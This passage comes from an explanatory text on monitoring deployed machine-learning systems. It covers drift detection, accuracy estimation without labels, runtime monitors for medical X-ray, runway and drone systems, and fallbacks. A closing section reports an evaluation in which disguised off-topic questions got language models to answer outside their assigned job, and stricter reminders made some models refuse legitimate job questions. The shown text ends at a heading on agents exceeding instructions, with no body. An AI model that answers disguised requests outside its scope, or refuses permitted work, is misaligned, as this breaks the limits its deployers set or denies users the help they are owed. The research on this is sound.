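An X-ray has millions of pixels, so the next step is to reduce each image to a few numbers. These can be the tool's own outputs or a summary from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many such methods in *Failing Loudly* and got the best results from statistical tests on the outputs of an already trained classifier.

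For a single number, such as the tool's score, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is a simple choice. Let *F*(*s*) be the share of scans that score *s* or less. The test finds the score at which the two windows differ most:

*D* = maxₛ |*F*_live(*s*) − *F*_ref(*s*)|

If nothing has changed, *D* exceeds 1.36 × √(1/*n* + 1/*m*) about 5 percent of the time, where *n* is the number of live scans and *m* the number of reference scans. For one day's 200 scans and 2,000 reference scans, this limit is 0.10. If the darker images reduce the share of scans below the alert threshold from 86 to 74 percent, *D* is at least 0.12 and the hospital gets an alarm the same day.

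The same test would almost certainly miss the fall in prevalence on any one day. Only 4 percent of the scans have moved from ill to healthy, so *D* cannot exceed 0.04 except by chance. At the alert threshold, the two distributions differ by 3.2 percentage points. Even with an unlimited reference window, the test's threshold for *D* falls to that level only after about 1,800 live scans, or nine days. Yet this small shift removes four fifths of the correct flags and hardly changes the number of false ones, so the size of a shift in the data is a poor guide to its consequences.

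When many numbers describe each image, the hospital can compare the average of each number in the two windows, usually after a transformation that also captures differences in spread and shape. This is the idea behind maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A permutation test sets the threshold for an alarm. The software pools the images from both windows, shuffles them into two random groups and measures the difference between the groups. It repeats this 999 times and raises an alarm if fewer than 5 percent of the shuffled differences are at least as large as the real one.

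Another option is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. The hospital labels each scan "old" or "new", trains the classifier on half of them and tests it on the rest. If the two windows do not differ, the classifier can only guess, and its AUROC will be close to 0.5. A common alarm threshold is 0.6. The scans that the classifier most confidently labels "new" also help staff find the cause of a shift. Rabanser and colleagues found this approach useful for judging whether a shift was harmful. But the classifier can also detect differences that do not affect the tool's performance. If a new scanner prints its name in the corner of each image, the classifier can separate the two windows perfectly even though the tool works as well as before.

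### How often the tests raise false alarms

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five popular tests for 30 simulated days on census records in which nothing had changed. The population stability index, a standard measure in credit scoring, divides values into ten bins and compares the share in each. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, but on an average of 1.6 days with 200. Chance explains much of this. With ten bins and a large reference window, random variation gives an index of about 9/*n* for *n* cases, which is 0.18 for 50 cases and close to the usual threshold of 0.2.

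The KS test raised a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at every sample size, and it detected up to 90 percent of the days on which Singh had shifted people's ages. The classifier detected at most 46 percent, and MMD with its default settings detected almost none. The KS test's false alarm rate looks somewhat too low, since a single test at the 5 percent level should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. Singh reports that a stricter threshold for testing many variables at once substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results list the same counts with and without it. The finding about small samples is more convincing because the arithmetic supports it.

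### Drift in chest X-rays

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used the first wave of COVID-19 as a natural test in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group near Toronto, using a classifier for 14 findings. For each comparison, they drew 500 images from one 30-day period and 500 from a later one, with 30 days in between. An MMD test on image summaries and classifier outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, although the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed.

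Kore and colleagues correctly conclude that performance figures are a poor way to detect drift, but a hospital could equally conclude that the drift was harmless, and the experiment cannot show whether it was. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUROC did not measure whether the classifier was useful for the new patients. The average can also hide a decline in performance on one finding. In simulated shifts, the averages changed by less than 3 percent while scores for single findings varied more. The ground truth came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and that software could have become less reliable during the pandemic.

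The team also simulated shifts by replacing part of the live window with one group of patients. Replacing 5 percent with patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but it took 30 percent with patients over 65. Part of the difference arose because older patients already made up 62 percent of the total, so replacing 30 percent of the window raised their share only to 73 percent. Even so, the older group's share had to rise by 11 percentage points to trigger an alarm, compared with 5 for the younger group, so a hospital that relies on one test may protect some groups less than others. The test never detected an increase in the share of men with 500 images, but with 4,000 it did once the team had replaced 40 percent of the window with men. The hospital with the X-ray tool would need 20 days to collect 4,000 scans.

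Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, examined whether such alarms are related to accuracy. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and changes in brightness, and gave them to two classifiers. A monitor that tested the classifiers' internal summaries of the images raised an alarm for 97 percent of the alterations, and one that tested their outputs did so for 52 percent. On unaltered images, both monitors gave false alarms 3 to 7 percent of the time.

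Badea and colleagues then made six changes to the classifiers' internal summaries that could not affect the outputs. Each classifier turns an image into 1,024 numbers and computes every output as a weighted sum of them. With only 18 outputs, there are many ways to change the 1,024 numbers so that the effects cancel out in every sum. The monitor on the internal summaries raised an alarm every time, and the monitor on the outputs never did. The alarms were correct because the numbers had changed, but no patient would have received a different result.

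Watching only the outputs was the better way to predict increases in the Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome), but the internal summaries better predicted losses in AUROC, so watching the outputs alone is not enough. Both classifiers were mediocre, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 the team had set in advance. The result with the harmless changes is still reliable, because it follows from the algebra and the team repeated it with two better models.

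### Estimating accuracy from confidence or disagreement

Some methods try to estimate accuracy itself. The simplest uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. If a model's confidence is well calibrated and averages 90 percent, about 90 percent of its answers are right. Neural networks are often overconfident, so developers correct the confidence scores using old cases with known answers. The estimate then depends on the correction also holding for new data. A related method subtracts any drop in average confidence from the accuracy on old cases, which assumes that confidence and accuracy fall by the same amount.

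Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues instead proposed using a confidence threshold in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). If the model was right on 900 of 1,000 old cases, the developer sets the threshold at the confidence level that exactly 900 of them exceed. If only 840 of 1,000 new cases exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 84 percent. This assumes that the share of cases above the threshold still matches the model's accuracy after the shift.

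The developer can also estimate the error rate by training two models on the same data from different random starting points and measuring the share of new cases on which they disagree. This works if the models tend to make different mistakes. If both learned to treat the same dark patch as healthy lung, they will agree on every such scan, and the estimate will miss those errors.

In Garg and colleagues' tests on images and text, the threshold method was usually off by less than 6 percentage points. When familiar categories contained kinds of objects the model had never seen, its average error rose to between 7 and 18 points, and the disagreement method was off by 21 to 30. Hospitals most need a reliable estimate when cases are unfamiliar.

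Overall accuracy is of little use for a rare finding, since a tool that never flagged anything would be right on 95 percent of the scans. A hospital can instead estimate sensitivity from calibrated probabilities. If the 28 flagged scans have an average probability of 32 percent and the 172 others average 0.6 percent, the hospital expects about 9 positives among the flagged scans and 1 among the others, so the estimated sensitivity is 90 percent. But this estimate depends on the tiny probabilities for the unflagged scans, which nobody checks. If the true figure for those scans were 1.2 percent, sensitivity would be only 82 percent.

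Calibration is often worst for the rarer class. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) therefore calibrate each class separately and combine several measures of confidence. They report 43 percent lower estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks. Their method still learns its corrections from the old data, so it relies on the same kind of assumption.

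### Why no method can detect every loss of accuracy

Garg and colleagues also proved that this dependence on assumptions is unavoidable. The accuracy of a model *f* on new data is

accuracy = Σₓ *P*_new(*x*) × *P*_new(*y* = *f*(*x*) | *x*)

where *x* is an input and *y* its correct answer. The first factor is how common each input is, and unlabelled data can supply it. The second is the chance that the model's answer for that input is correct. Unlabelled data contain no information about it, and the old labelled data show only what it used to be. Without an assumption that connects the old chance to the new one, the same unlabelled data are compatible with many different accuracies.

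For example, suppose the X-ray tool flags every scan with a certain shadow, and one day the number of flags jumps from 28 to 44. There are at least three possible explanations:

| What happened | Correct flags | Missed findings | Wrong answers in 200 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More patients are ill (15 percent instead of 5) | 27 of 44 | 3 | 20 |
| More scans have the shadow, which is as good a sign of illness as before | 14 of 44 | 1 | 31 |
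| A scanner fault adds the shadow to 16 healthy scans | 9 of 44 | 1 | 36 |

In the first case, the tool's error rate is still 10 percent and its flags are more likely to be right than before. In the last case, the error rate is 18 percent and four flags in five are wrong. If all the shadows look alike, no calculation on the unlabelled scans can tell these cases apart, so a method that gives the right error rate for a rise in illness must give the wrong one for a scanner fault.

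The proof does not rule out methods that rely on a stated assumption. If the hospital knows that only prevalence has changed, it can work out the new prevalence from the number of flags, as in the first row. Real images also contain more detail than one shadow, and a scanner fault may look different from disease. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) uses such detail to distinguish prevalence shift, input shift and a mixture of both. The distinction matters because correcting for a change in prevalence when the scanner is the real cause can make the tool's probabilities much worse.

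### Monitors that look for harmful change

Several recent methods try to raise an alarm only when accuracy has probably fallen. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) trains a small second model to predict from signals such as confidence whether each answer is right. It then applies a non-inferiority test, as MASAI did, and declares the original model suitable for new data only if the data rule out a loss of accuracy greater than a chosen margin. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive". Requiring this evidence is the right default, because too little data then leads to caution instead of reassurance.

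In nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images, the filter never approved a model whose accuracy had fallen by more than 3 percentage points. It wrongly approved about 2 to 3 percent of all cases in which accuracy had fallen. It also withheld approval from some models that had not got worse, mainly when the difference in accuracy was small. The filter covers only input shift, and its guarantee requires the second model to be calibrated on the new data. Pouget and colleagues therefore recommend checking a small labelled sample from each new user. If the sample shows that the second model overestimates accuracy by 4 points on the new data, compared with 1 point on the old, a margin of 5 points should shrink by the 3-point difference, to 2.

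Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, also train a second model, which predicts the size of each error. Its predictions can be inaccurate as long as they usually rank large errors above small ones. The monitor tracks the share of cases with a high predicted error and raises an alarm when that share clearly increases. Like the betting method for confirmed cases, it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. In simulated shifts, it detected 83 percent of the harmful ones, and 11 percent of its alarms were false.

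On real differences between American states and years, only about 2 percent of the monitor's alarms were false, but it found just 48 percent of the harmful shifts. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been trivial. The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that cases with a high predicted error but a correct answer do not become more common. A new scanner whose images look odd but are easy to read would violate this assumption.

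Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement. Their method, D3M, creates many slight variations of a model's final layer and measures how far they can depart from the model's usual answers. It raises an alarm when the largest disagreement is unusually high compared with old data. The team tested it on three data sets where accuracy was known to have fallen, allowing false alarms 10 percent of the time. The table gives the share of trials in which each method detected the problem from 50 cases:

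| Method | Heart disease records | Everyday photographs | Lymph node slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on model outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Classifier telling old data from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| MMD with learned features | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Detectron, an older disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The classifier was the best method on the heart disease records and nearly useless on the photographs, so a hospital can't choose a monitor by its results on someone else's data. Detectron did better than D3M on two of the three data sets, and D3M's results varied a lot between runs on the heart disease records. But Detectron needs the original training data during monitoring, which privacy rules may forbid.

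Nguyen and colleagues then tested D3M on a model that predicts death within 14 days from hospital records. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and ran it on data from later six-month periods. The data drifted but the model remained about as accurate, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then included older patients in the test data, accuracy fell and D3M detected it. Hospitals want a monitor to behave this way, although these results come from only one prediction task.

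### Responding to an alarm

After an alarm, engineers first need to find the cause. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies of monitoring, gives the example of a website whose records suddenly show fewer visits from young users. The right response is to wait if an advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers has changed the mix for a week, to retrain the model if a competitor's sale has changed how young people shop, and to repair the software if an update has corrupted the records. The statistics are the same in all three cases, so engineers need other information, such as error logs and the dates of campaigns. For the X-ray tool, they could use a list of scanner repairs, software updates and changes in referrals.

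Even when the cause is known, it takes a check against ground truth to establish whether accuracy has fallen. How sensitive the alarm is should depend on how much work this check takes. A radiologist needs about 90 hours to reread every scan for nine days, which is how long the CUSUM chart needs to detect a fall in sensitivity to 0.80. A daily drift test at the 5 percent level gives about 18 false alarms a year, which would require about 1,600 hours of rereading. At the 0.1 percent level, a false alarm comes about once in three years, but the test misses smaller shifts.

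Checks can cost less when a second source of labels, such as an AI grader, is available. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes software that combines a few human labels in each batch with many cheaper ones. When the cheaper labels are informative, the software can detect a decline sooner than it could from the human labels alone, with the same limit on false alarms.

The hospital also has to keep rereading a random sample of scans even when there is no alarm, because the new guideline in the earlier example would halve the tool's sensitivity without triggering any of these monitors. But its radiologists would know about the guideline, so the hospital would catch this failure on the day it began if it had a rule to check the tool against ground truth after any change of definition, scanner or software.

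## Detecting a single case outside the validated conditions

Drift tests compare hundreds of cases at a time, so they cannot protect one unusual patient. The developer validated the X-ray tool only on adults. Suppose the hospital sends it 199 scans of adults and one of a tall twelve-year-old. One scan in 200 barely changes any average, so no drift test will raise an alarm. To catch that scan, the hospital needs a runtime monitor, software that checks each case as it arrives and can withhold the system's output.

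### Three kinds of runtime monitor

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts runtime monitors by whether they examine the operating conditions, the input, or the model itself.

An ODD monitor compares the operating conditions with the written ranges. It usually gets these conditions from a separate source, such as an altimeter or a patient record. The record gives the patient's age, so an ODD monitor would stop the twelve-year-old's scan. A monitor that checks only the image or the model could easily miss it, because a tall child's chest looks much like a small adult's.

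An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares the input with the training data. If a worn detector plate adds noise to an adult's scan, the age, view and scanner model are still within their ranges, but the image is unlike those the tool learned from. Monitoring the model's internal values instead of the input may not help. When Dario and colleagues added heavy noise to pictures of runways, their runway-detection model failed on 82 percent of them. A check of simple image properties rejected all the pictures the model failed on, while a monitor of the model's internal values rejected only about 6 percent of them.

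An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks the model's internal values or output for signs of failure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives examples from a traffic sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training images hardly cover it. The detector may also have failed to learn another European sign because of how its developer trained it. On a clear day, that sign would pass checks of the conditions and the image, so only an OMS monitor could catch the error.

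*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a monitor that discards a prediction if the model has not detected the features it normally relies on to make it. This check is useful because an image can look valid and produce a confident output even when the model has not detected those features.

### Scoring how unfamiliar a case is

Many monitors reduce a case to one number and raise an alarm when it is too high. The three common scores below use the model's outputs or internal values. Dario and colleagues would therefore class them as OMS monitors, although most researchers call them OOD detectors.

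The simplest uses the model's confidence. The last step of a classifier, called softmax, turns a raw score *a* for each possible answer into probabilities that add up to 1:

*pₖ* = e^(*aₖ*) ÷ Σⱼ e^(*aⱼ*)

The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability, and the unfamiliarity score is

*s*(*x*) = 1 − maxₖ *pₖ*

Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give a largest probability of 0.94 and an unfamiliarity of 0.06. Raw scores of 2, 1.5 and 1 give a largest probability of 0.51 and an unfamiliarity of 0.49. This method needs no extra training, and Li, Lu and colleagues write in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that it is still highly competitive with more elaborate methods.

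The Mahalanobis distance uses the model's features, the list of numbers *v* with which the model summarises an image just before choosing an answer. The developer calculates the average features *μ* of each class of training images and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average:

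*s*(*x*) = min_c (*v* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*v* − *μ*_c)

Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. A scan with both features 2 above average scores 4.2. A scan with one feature 2 above average and the other 2 below scores 80, although its straight-line distance from the average is the same. The second scan scores much higher because the two features almost always rise and fall together in the training data.

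The nearest-neighbour distance compares a case with individual training images:

*s*(*x*) = ‖*v*(*x*) − *v*(*x*₍ₖ₎)‖

Here *x*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th closest training image. If *k* is 10 and the training data include thirty patients with an unusual implant, a new patient with that implant probably has ten close neighbours and gets a low score. The Mahalanobis distance might give the same patient a high score, because thirty patients hardly affect the average of a large class. But the nearest-neighbour method has to store the features of every training image and search them for each new case.

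For all three scores, the monitor raises an alarm if *s*(*x*) ≥ *λ*, the rule given in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026). Developers often set the threshold *λ* using only familiar cases. The developer of the X-ray tool could score 2,000 scans held out of training and choose the value that 100 of them exceed. The false alarm rate would then be 5 percent, or about ten scans a day.

This procedure does not show how many unfamiliar cases the monitor will catch. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that let 95 percent of familiar photographs through. On average, the confidence-based scores missed more than 60 percent of the unfamiliar photographs.

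### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Li and colleagues argue that no better formula will solve this problem, because a classifier learns only the features that separate its training classes. They trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Because it had not learned to distinguish dogs from cats, the two had similar features, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.54. Confidence can also be low for familiar inputs. A classifier gives low confidence to photographs that contain several objects, even after training on many of them, because more than one label is correct.

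The team also tested the usual remedies. Combining confidence with distance helped on some data sets and not on others. Training a classifier to be unsure about a collection of odd images helped it detect most new kinds of object, but lowered its accuracy on altered images of familiar objects by more than 10 percent. Another remedy is to add an "anything else" class. A classifier for keyboards and porcupines, trained with cups and skyscrapers as examples of this class, correctly put bottles and cans in it, but did not reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Larger models trained on more data did better, but the improvement was slow.

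A separate objection is that detecting unfamiliar inputs is the wrong goal. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs on which it is right:

*D_f* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

where Ω(*x*) is the correct answer. A perfect monitor would accept everything in this set and reject everything else. Familiarity is only a rough guide to membership, since a model can be right about a strange image and wrong about an ordinary one. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend judging monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites recent studies in which methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs generally did worse at detecting failures.

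*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues that a system in use will receive both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so researchers should test it on both together and judge the system as a whole. This is more realistic than scoring each kind separately.

A hospital also has a reason to flag some cases that the model gets right. Suppose the X-ray tool correctly reads nine out of ten scans from a scanner on which nobody has tested it. A monitor that flags all ten has raised nine false alarms if its purpose is to catch errors, but none if its purpose is to keep the tool within its validated conditions. The hospital should choose between these purposes before it compares monitors. If it chooses the second, the monitor should compare new scans with those in the validation study rather than the training data, which may include scanners for which the developer never measured the tool's accuracy.

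### An experiment on runway detection

Dario and colleagues tried all three kinds of monitor on a small object detector that finds the runway in images taken during a landing. They trained the detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

Their ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the limits of a normal approach, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges, and rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images. The OMS monitor checked values from the model's last layer. The team had recorded these values for correct detections and drawn boxes around groups of them, and the monitor rejected a detection if its values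 fell outside all the boxes.

The model was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images, which includes images where it found the runway but marked its position too loosely. The table gives percentages of all images, except for the last column, which follows from the others:

| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected | Share of rejections that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
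| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds complement each other. But the monitors also rejected 41 percent of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have reduced the accepted errors from 20.2 to 12.0 percent of all images, only slightly worse than the 10.5 percent the monitors achieved. The results were still wrong for 17.7 percent of the images that passed all three checks, compared with 20.2 percent without monitoring, so a pilot could trust them only slightly more.

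The ODD and OOD monitors did barely better than chance on these images. The model was right on 78 percent of the images outside the ODD, so being outside the ODD was not, on its own, a good sign of failure. The OMS monitor was more selective.

The OOD monitor did better in a second test, in which the team damaged the images with noise, fog, blur and extra brightness. With medium defocus blur, the model was wrong on 42 percent of the images, and the monitor rejected all of them, including those the model got right. That amounts to switching the system off, which is reasonable if the camera is broken. But with medium frosted blur, the model was wrong on 39 percent of the images, and the monitor caught only about a sixth of these errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

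### Flight tests over a landing site

An ODD monitor helped more clearly when the German Aerospace Center flew the people-detecting drone whose written ODD appeared earlier. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve flights over an airfield in October 2022, with mannequins in place of people. Some flights deliberately went outside that ODD, at 10 or 80 metres instead of 20 to 50, at 15 metres per second, or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees.

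The flights produced 6,993 images, and the team labelled a random 587 of them by hand. Over all flights, precision was 0.74, meaning 74 percent of detections were correct. Recall (sensitivity) was 0.51, so the software missed about half of the mannequins. On images taken within the ODD, precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.87.

These results show that the limits exclude conditions in which the detector performs poorly. The size of the improvement depends on the flight plan, since more flights at 80 metres would probably have lowered the overall figures and made the monitor look even better. The flights outside the altitude limits were also well beyond them. Nobody flew at 55 metres, so the results do not show whether 50 metres is the right limit.

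Even within the ODD, the detector missed 13 percent of the mannequins. The drone can process up to 15 images a second, so it has many chances to detect each person. If misses were independent, two images would reduce the miss rate to 1.7 percent. But a person in grey clothes on grey concrete may be just as hard to detect in the next image.

For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second, so its altitude, speed and camera angle did not reveal the fault. The images' brightness, saturation and entropy also changed little, but the edge measure dropped sharply. Its highest value with the tape was 0.01, and its lowest value in the other images was 0.1. Any threshold between these values would have separated the two groups, but a slightly dirty lens would be harder to detect.

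### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 percent of the scans that reach the X-ray tool are outside its envelope. A monitor catches 95 percent of them and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the others. In 10,000 scans:

- 100 are outside the envelope, and the monitor flags 95 of them
- 9,900 are inside it, and the monitor flags 495 of them

Only 95 of the 590 alarms (16 percent) are correct. At 200 scans a day, the radiologists get about twelve alarms, ten of them false. With the same false alarm rate, the monitors in Li and colleagues' tests caught less than 40 percent of unfamiliar images, so at most about 7 percent of their alarms would be correct.

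Published benchmarks can hide this problem because they often report the AUROC, which does not depend on how common unfamiliar cases are. If the scores of scans inside and outside the envelope follow bell curves of equal width, the monitor in the example has an AUROC of 0.99. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends also reporting the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more informative when unfamiliar cases are rare. A hospital should ask for the expected number of true and false alarms per day for its own case mix.

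False alarms take time, and twelve alarms at three minutes each take 36 minutes a day. The greater danger is alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding carefully because most alarms have been false. If the radiologists come to dismiss half of the alarms unread, the share of outside scans that anyone examines drops from 95 to about 48 percent, even though the monitor has not changed.

The hospital can raise the threshold to lower the false alarm rate to 1 percent. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the share of outside scans caught then falls to 83 percent. The radiologists get fewer than four alarms a day, and nearly half are correct, but the monitor misses an outside scan about every three days instead of every ten. This is probably a good trade-off if the radiologists actually give each alarm more attention.

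Exact checks also help where they are possible. Comparing a patient's age with a limit of 18 produces a false alarm only when the record is wrong, so the hospital should not use an image score for this check. Software can also combine related alarms. If a scanner fault makes 60 scans in a row look strange, one message about the scanner is more useful than 60 separate alarms about patients.

Sounding a separate alarm for each image is impractical with video. At 15 images a second, a false alarm rate of 5 percent means 45 false alarms a minute. Torens and colleagues instead give the pilot a warning light and a count of the images from the last 30 seconds that were outside the ODD. A sudden rise in that count is much easier to act on than separate alarms.

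### Warning the doctor about an unusual patient

*Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper from the American health policy think tank Paragon Health Institute, proposes software that would warn doctors when a patient's image is very different from the images the manufacturer used to train and test a device. The doctor could then choose not to use the device, seek a second check of its output, or use the output with less confidence.

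The proposal, called Digital Similarity Analysis, has some practical advantages. It assesses the individual image, so it could flag one that shows unusual anatomy or comes from an unusual scanner, even if the training data included many people of the patient's age, sex and ethnicity. The manufacturer would not have to publish its data, because it could run the comparison on its own computers or on a secure outside service. Paragon Health Institute would also give the testing data more weight than the training data, which is sensible because the testing data provide the evidence that the device works.

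The software does not exist yet, and Paragon Health Institute acknowledges that someone still has to test which thresholds justify a warning. It also states that an unusual image does not predict that the device will fail. The option of "less confidence" is therefore hard to use, because a doctor who knows that an image is unusual, but not how often the device is wrong on such images, can only guess how much to discount the result.

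Manufacturers could supply the missing figure by measuring accuracy separately for the least similar 5 percent of images. Suppose the X-ray tool's sensitivity in this group is about 0.70. Estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 scans that show the finding. At a prevalence of 5 percent, that requires 1,600 unusual scans, and finding those requires 32,000 scans in all, or 160 days of traffic at one hospital. Several hospitals together could collect them in a few weeks, and the doctor's warning could then include a measured error rate.

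### Fallbacks that work in time

When a monitor rejects a case, the case must be handled another way before the patient or passenger comes to harm.

Abstaining is the easiest fallback when the old way of working is still in place. If the X-ray tool rejects a scan, the scan can stay in the ordinary queue for a radiologist to read. The screen has to show that the tool did not assess the scan, or the radiologist may take the missing flag to mean that nothing is urgent. Abstaining also requires spare capacity. If the hospital has reduced its staff because the tool sorts the queue so well, nobody may have time to read the rejected scans on a day when a scanner fault makes the tool reject them all.

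Handing over to a person takes longer, because the person must notice the alarm, understand the situation and act. The warning therefore has to come early enough:

warning distance = speed × (detection time + reaction time + time to act)

Suppose the drone is climbing towards its limit of 50 metres at 1 metre per second. If the monitor needs 1 second, the pilot 5 seconds to take over and the drone 2 seconds to level off, the warning must come at 42 metres. At 2 metres per second, it must come at 34 metres, almost in the middle of the permitted range. A warning at 45 metres, the bound in the group's earlier design, would come too late in both cases.

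The person also needs better information than the system had. Torens and colleagues always show the camera picture to the pilot, who can then look for people when the software's output is unreliable. This works if the drone is flying too fast for the detector but the picture is still clear. If tape or dirt covers the lens, the pilot sees the same blurred picture as the software and needs a second camera or someone on the ground.

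Some systems can switch to a simpler controller that engineers have fully verified. Aviation engineers call this runtime assurance. A complex function flies the aircraft until a safety monitor hands control to the simpler controller, which might only hold the aircraft level or keep it in place. The switch must happen while the simpler controller can still recover the aircraft, and that controller must not depend on the sensor that failed. Engineers also have to prevent rapid switching near a limit. For example, the monitor could reject the detector's output above 50 metres and accept it again only below 45.

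This fallback is harder to provide for perception. Ferreira and colleagues point out that some tasks, such as finding pedestrians in ordinary camera images, have no alternative to machine learning. A backup sensor can help after a camera fault, but not when the model has no category for an object. For example, if a car's software was never trained to recognize dogs, the car has to respond safely to a dog in front of it without identifying it.

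Stopping takes distance and a safe place. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 30 metres in a one-second detection delay and another 90 while braking at 5 metres per second squared, so it has to start detecting a fog bank at least 120 metres away to stop before entering it. A car stopped in a motorway lane is also a new hazard. A drone can hover while a pilot decides, but only if it has enough battery left to reach another landing site.

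Another difficulty is that the German drone's ODD ends 20 metres above the ground. An air taxi with the same limits could check for people before its final descent but would have to reject the detector's output for the last 20 metres. At 2 metres per second, those 20 metres take ten seconds, and the air taxi would have no validated way to detect a person who walked onto the landing site during that time.

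### Keeping language models within their scope

A company that builds a banking assistant on a general language model wants it to refuse questions about unrelated topics such as medicine. Older dialogue systems assigned each request to one of a fixed list of purposes, and *GOLD* (2021) describes how developers flagged requests when the highest probability for any purpose was low or the request was far from known examples. For current assistants, developers can use a scope classifier to check each request before it reaches the model, or list the permitted topics in the prompt and rely on the model to refuse everything else.

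Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well models follow such prompts. They gave each model 21 jobs, including bank assistant and medical scheduler, and asked it questions relevant to each job. They also asked exam questions on unrelated subjects, first as written and then disguised as part of the job.

| Model | Job questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
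|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, accepted about 92 percent of on-topic questions on average but refused only about 64 percent of off-topic ones. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the exact figures are out of date.

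Here too, the share of refusals that are mistakes depends on the base rate of off-topic requests. If 50 of every 1,000 requests are off-topic, Gemini 2.5 Pro would refuse nearly all of them, along with about 50 legitimate requests, so about half of its refusals would be mistakes. GPT-5 would refuse about 9 legitimate requests and answer 1 of the 50 off-topic ones, or 18 if users disguised them.

Stricter instructions can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Lei and colleagues followed each request with a reminder to return to the original instructions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, refusals of disguised questions rose from 37 to 94 percent, but acceptance of job questions fell from 97 to 57 percent. With Llama-3.3, refusals of disguised questions rose from 4 to 85 percent, and acceptance of job questions barely fell. A developer therefore has to remeasure both error rates after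 every change of prompt or model.

One mistake can also lead to more. As a human resources assistant, Llama-3.3 refused 69 percent of disguised questions at the start of a conversation, but only 3 percent after it had answered one. Tests with single questions therefore do not show how a model will behave over a whole conversation. After detecting a mistake, a developer could end the conversation or start a new one.

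Off-topic exam questions are also easier to recognise than many requests outside validated conditions. If a hospital has validated its discharge-letter assistant only for adults, a letter about a child is still on topic and looks almost the same as one about an adult. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) used a model's internal features to detect out-of-scope requests and found that those close to the permitted topics were much harder to detect than distant ones. The hospital should take the patient's age from the record, as it does for the X-ray tool, rather than rely on a topic classifier.

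### Agents that exceed their instructions

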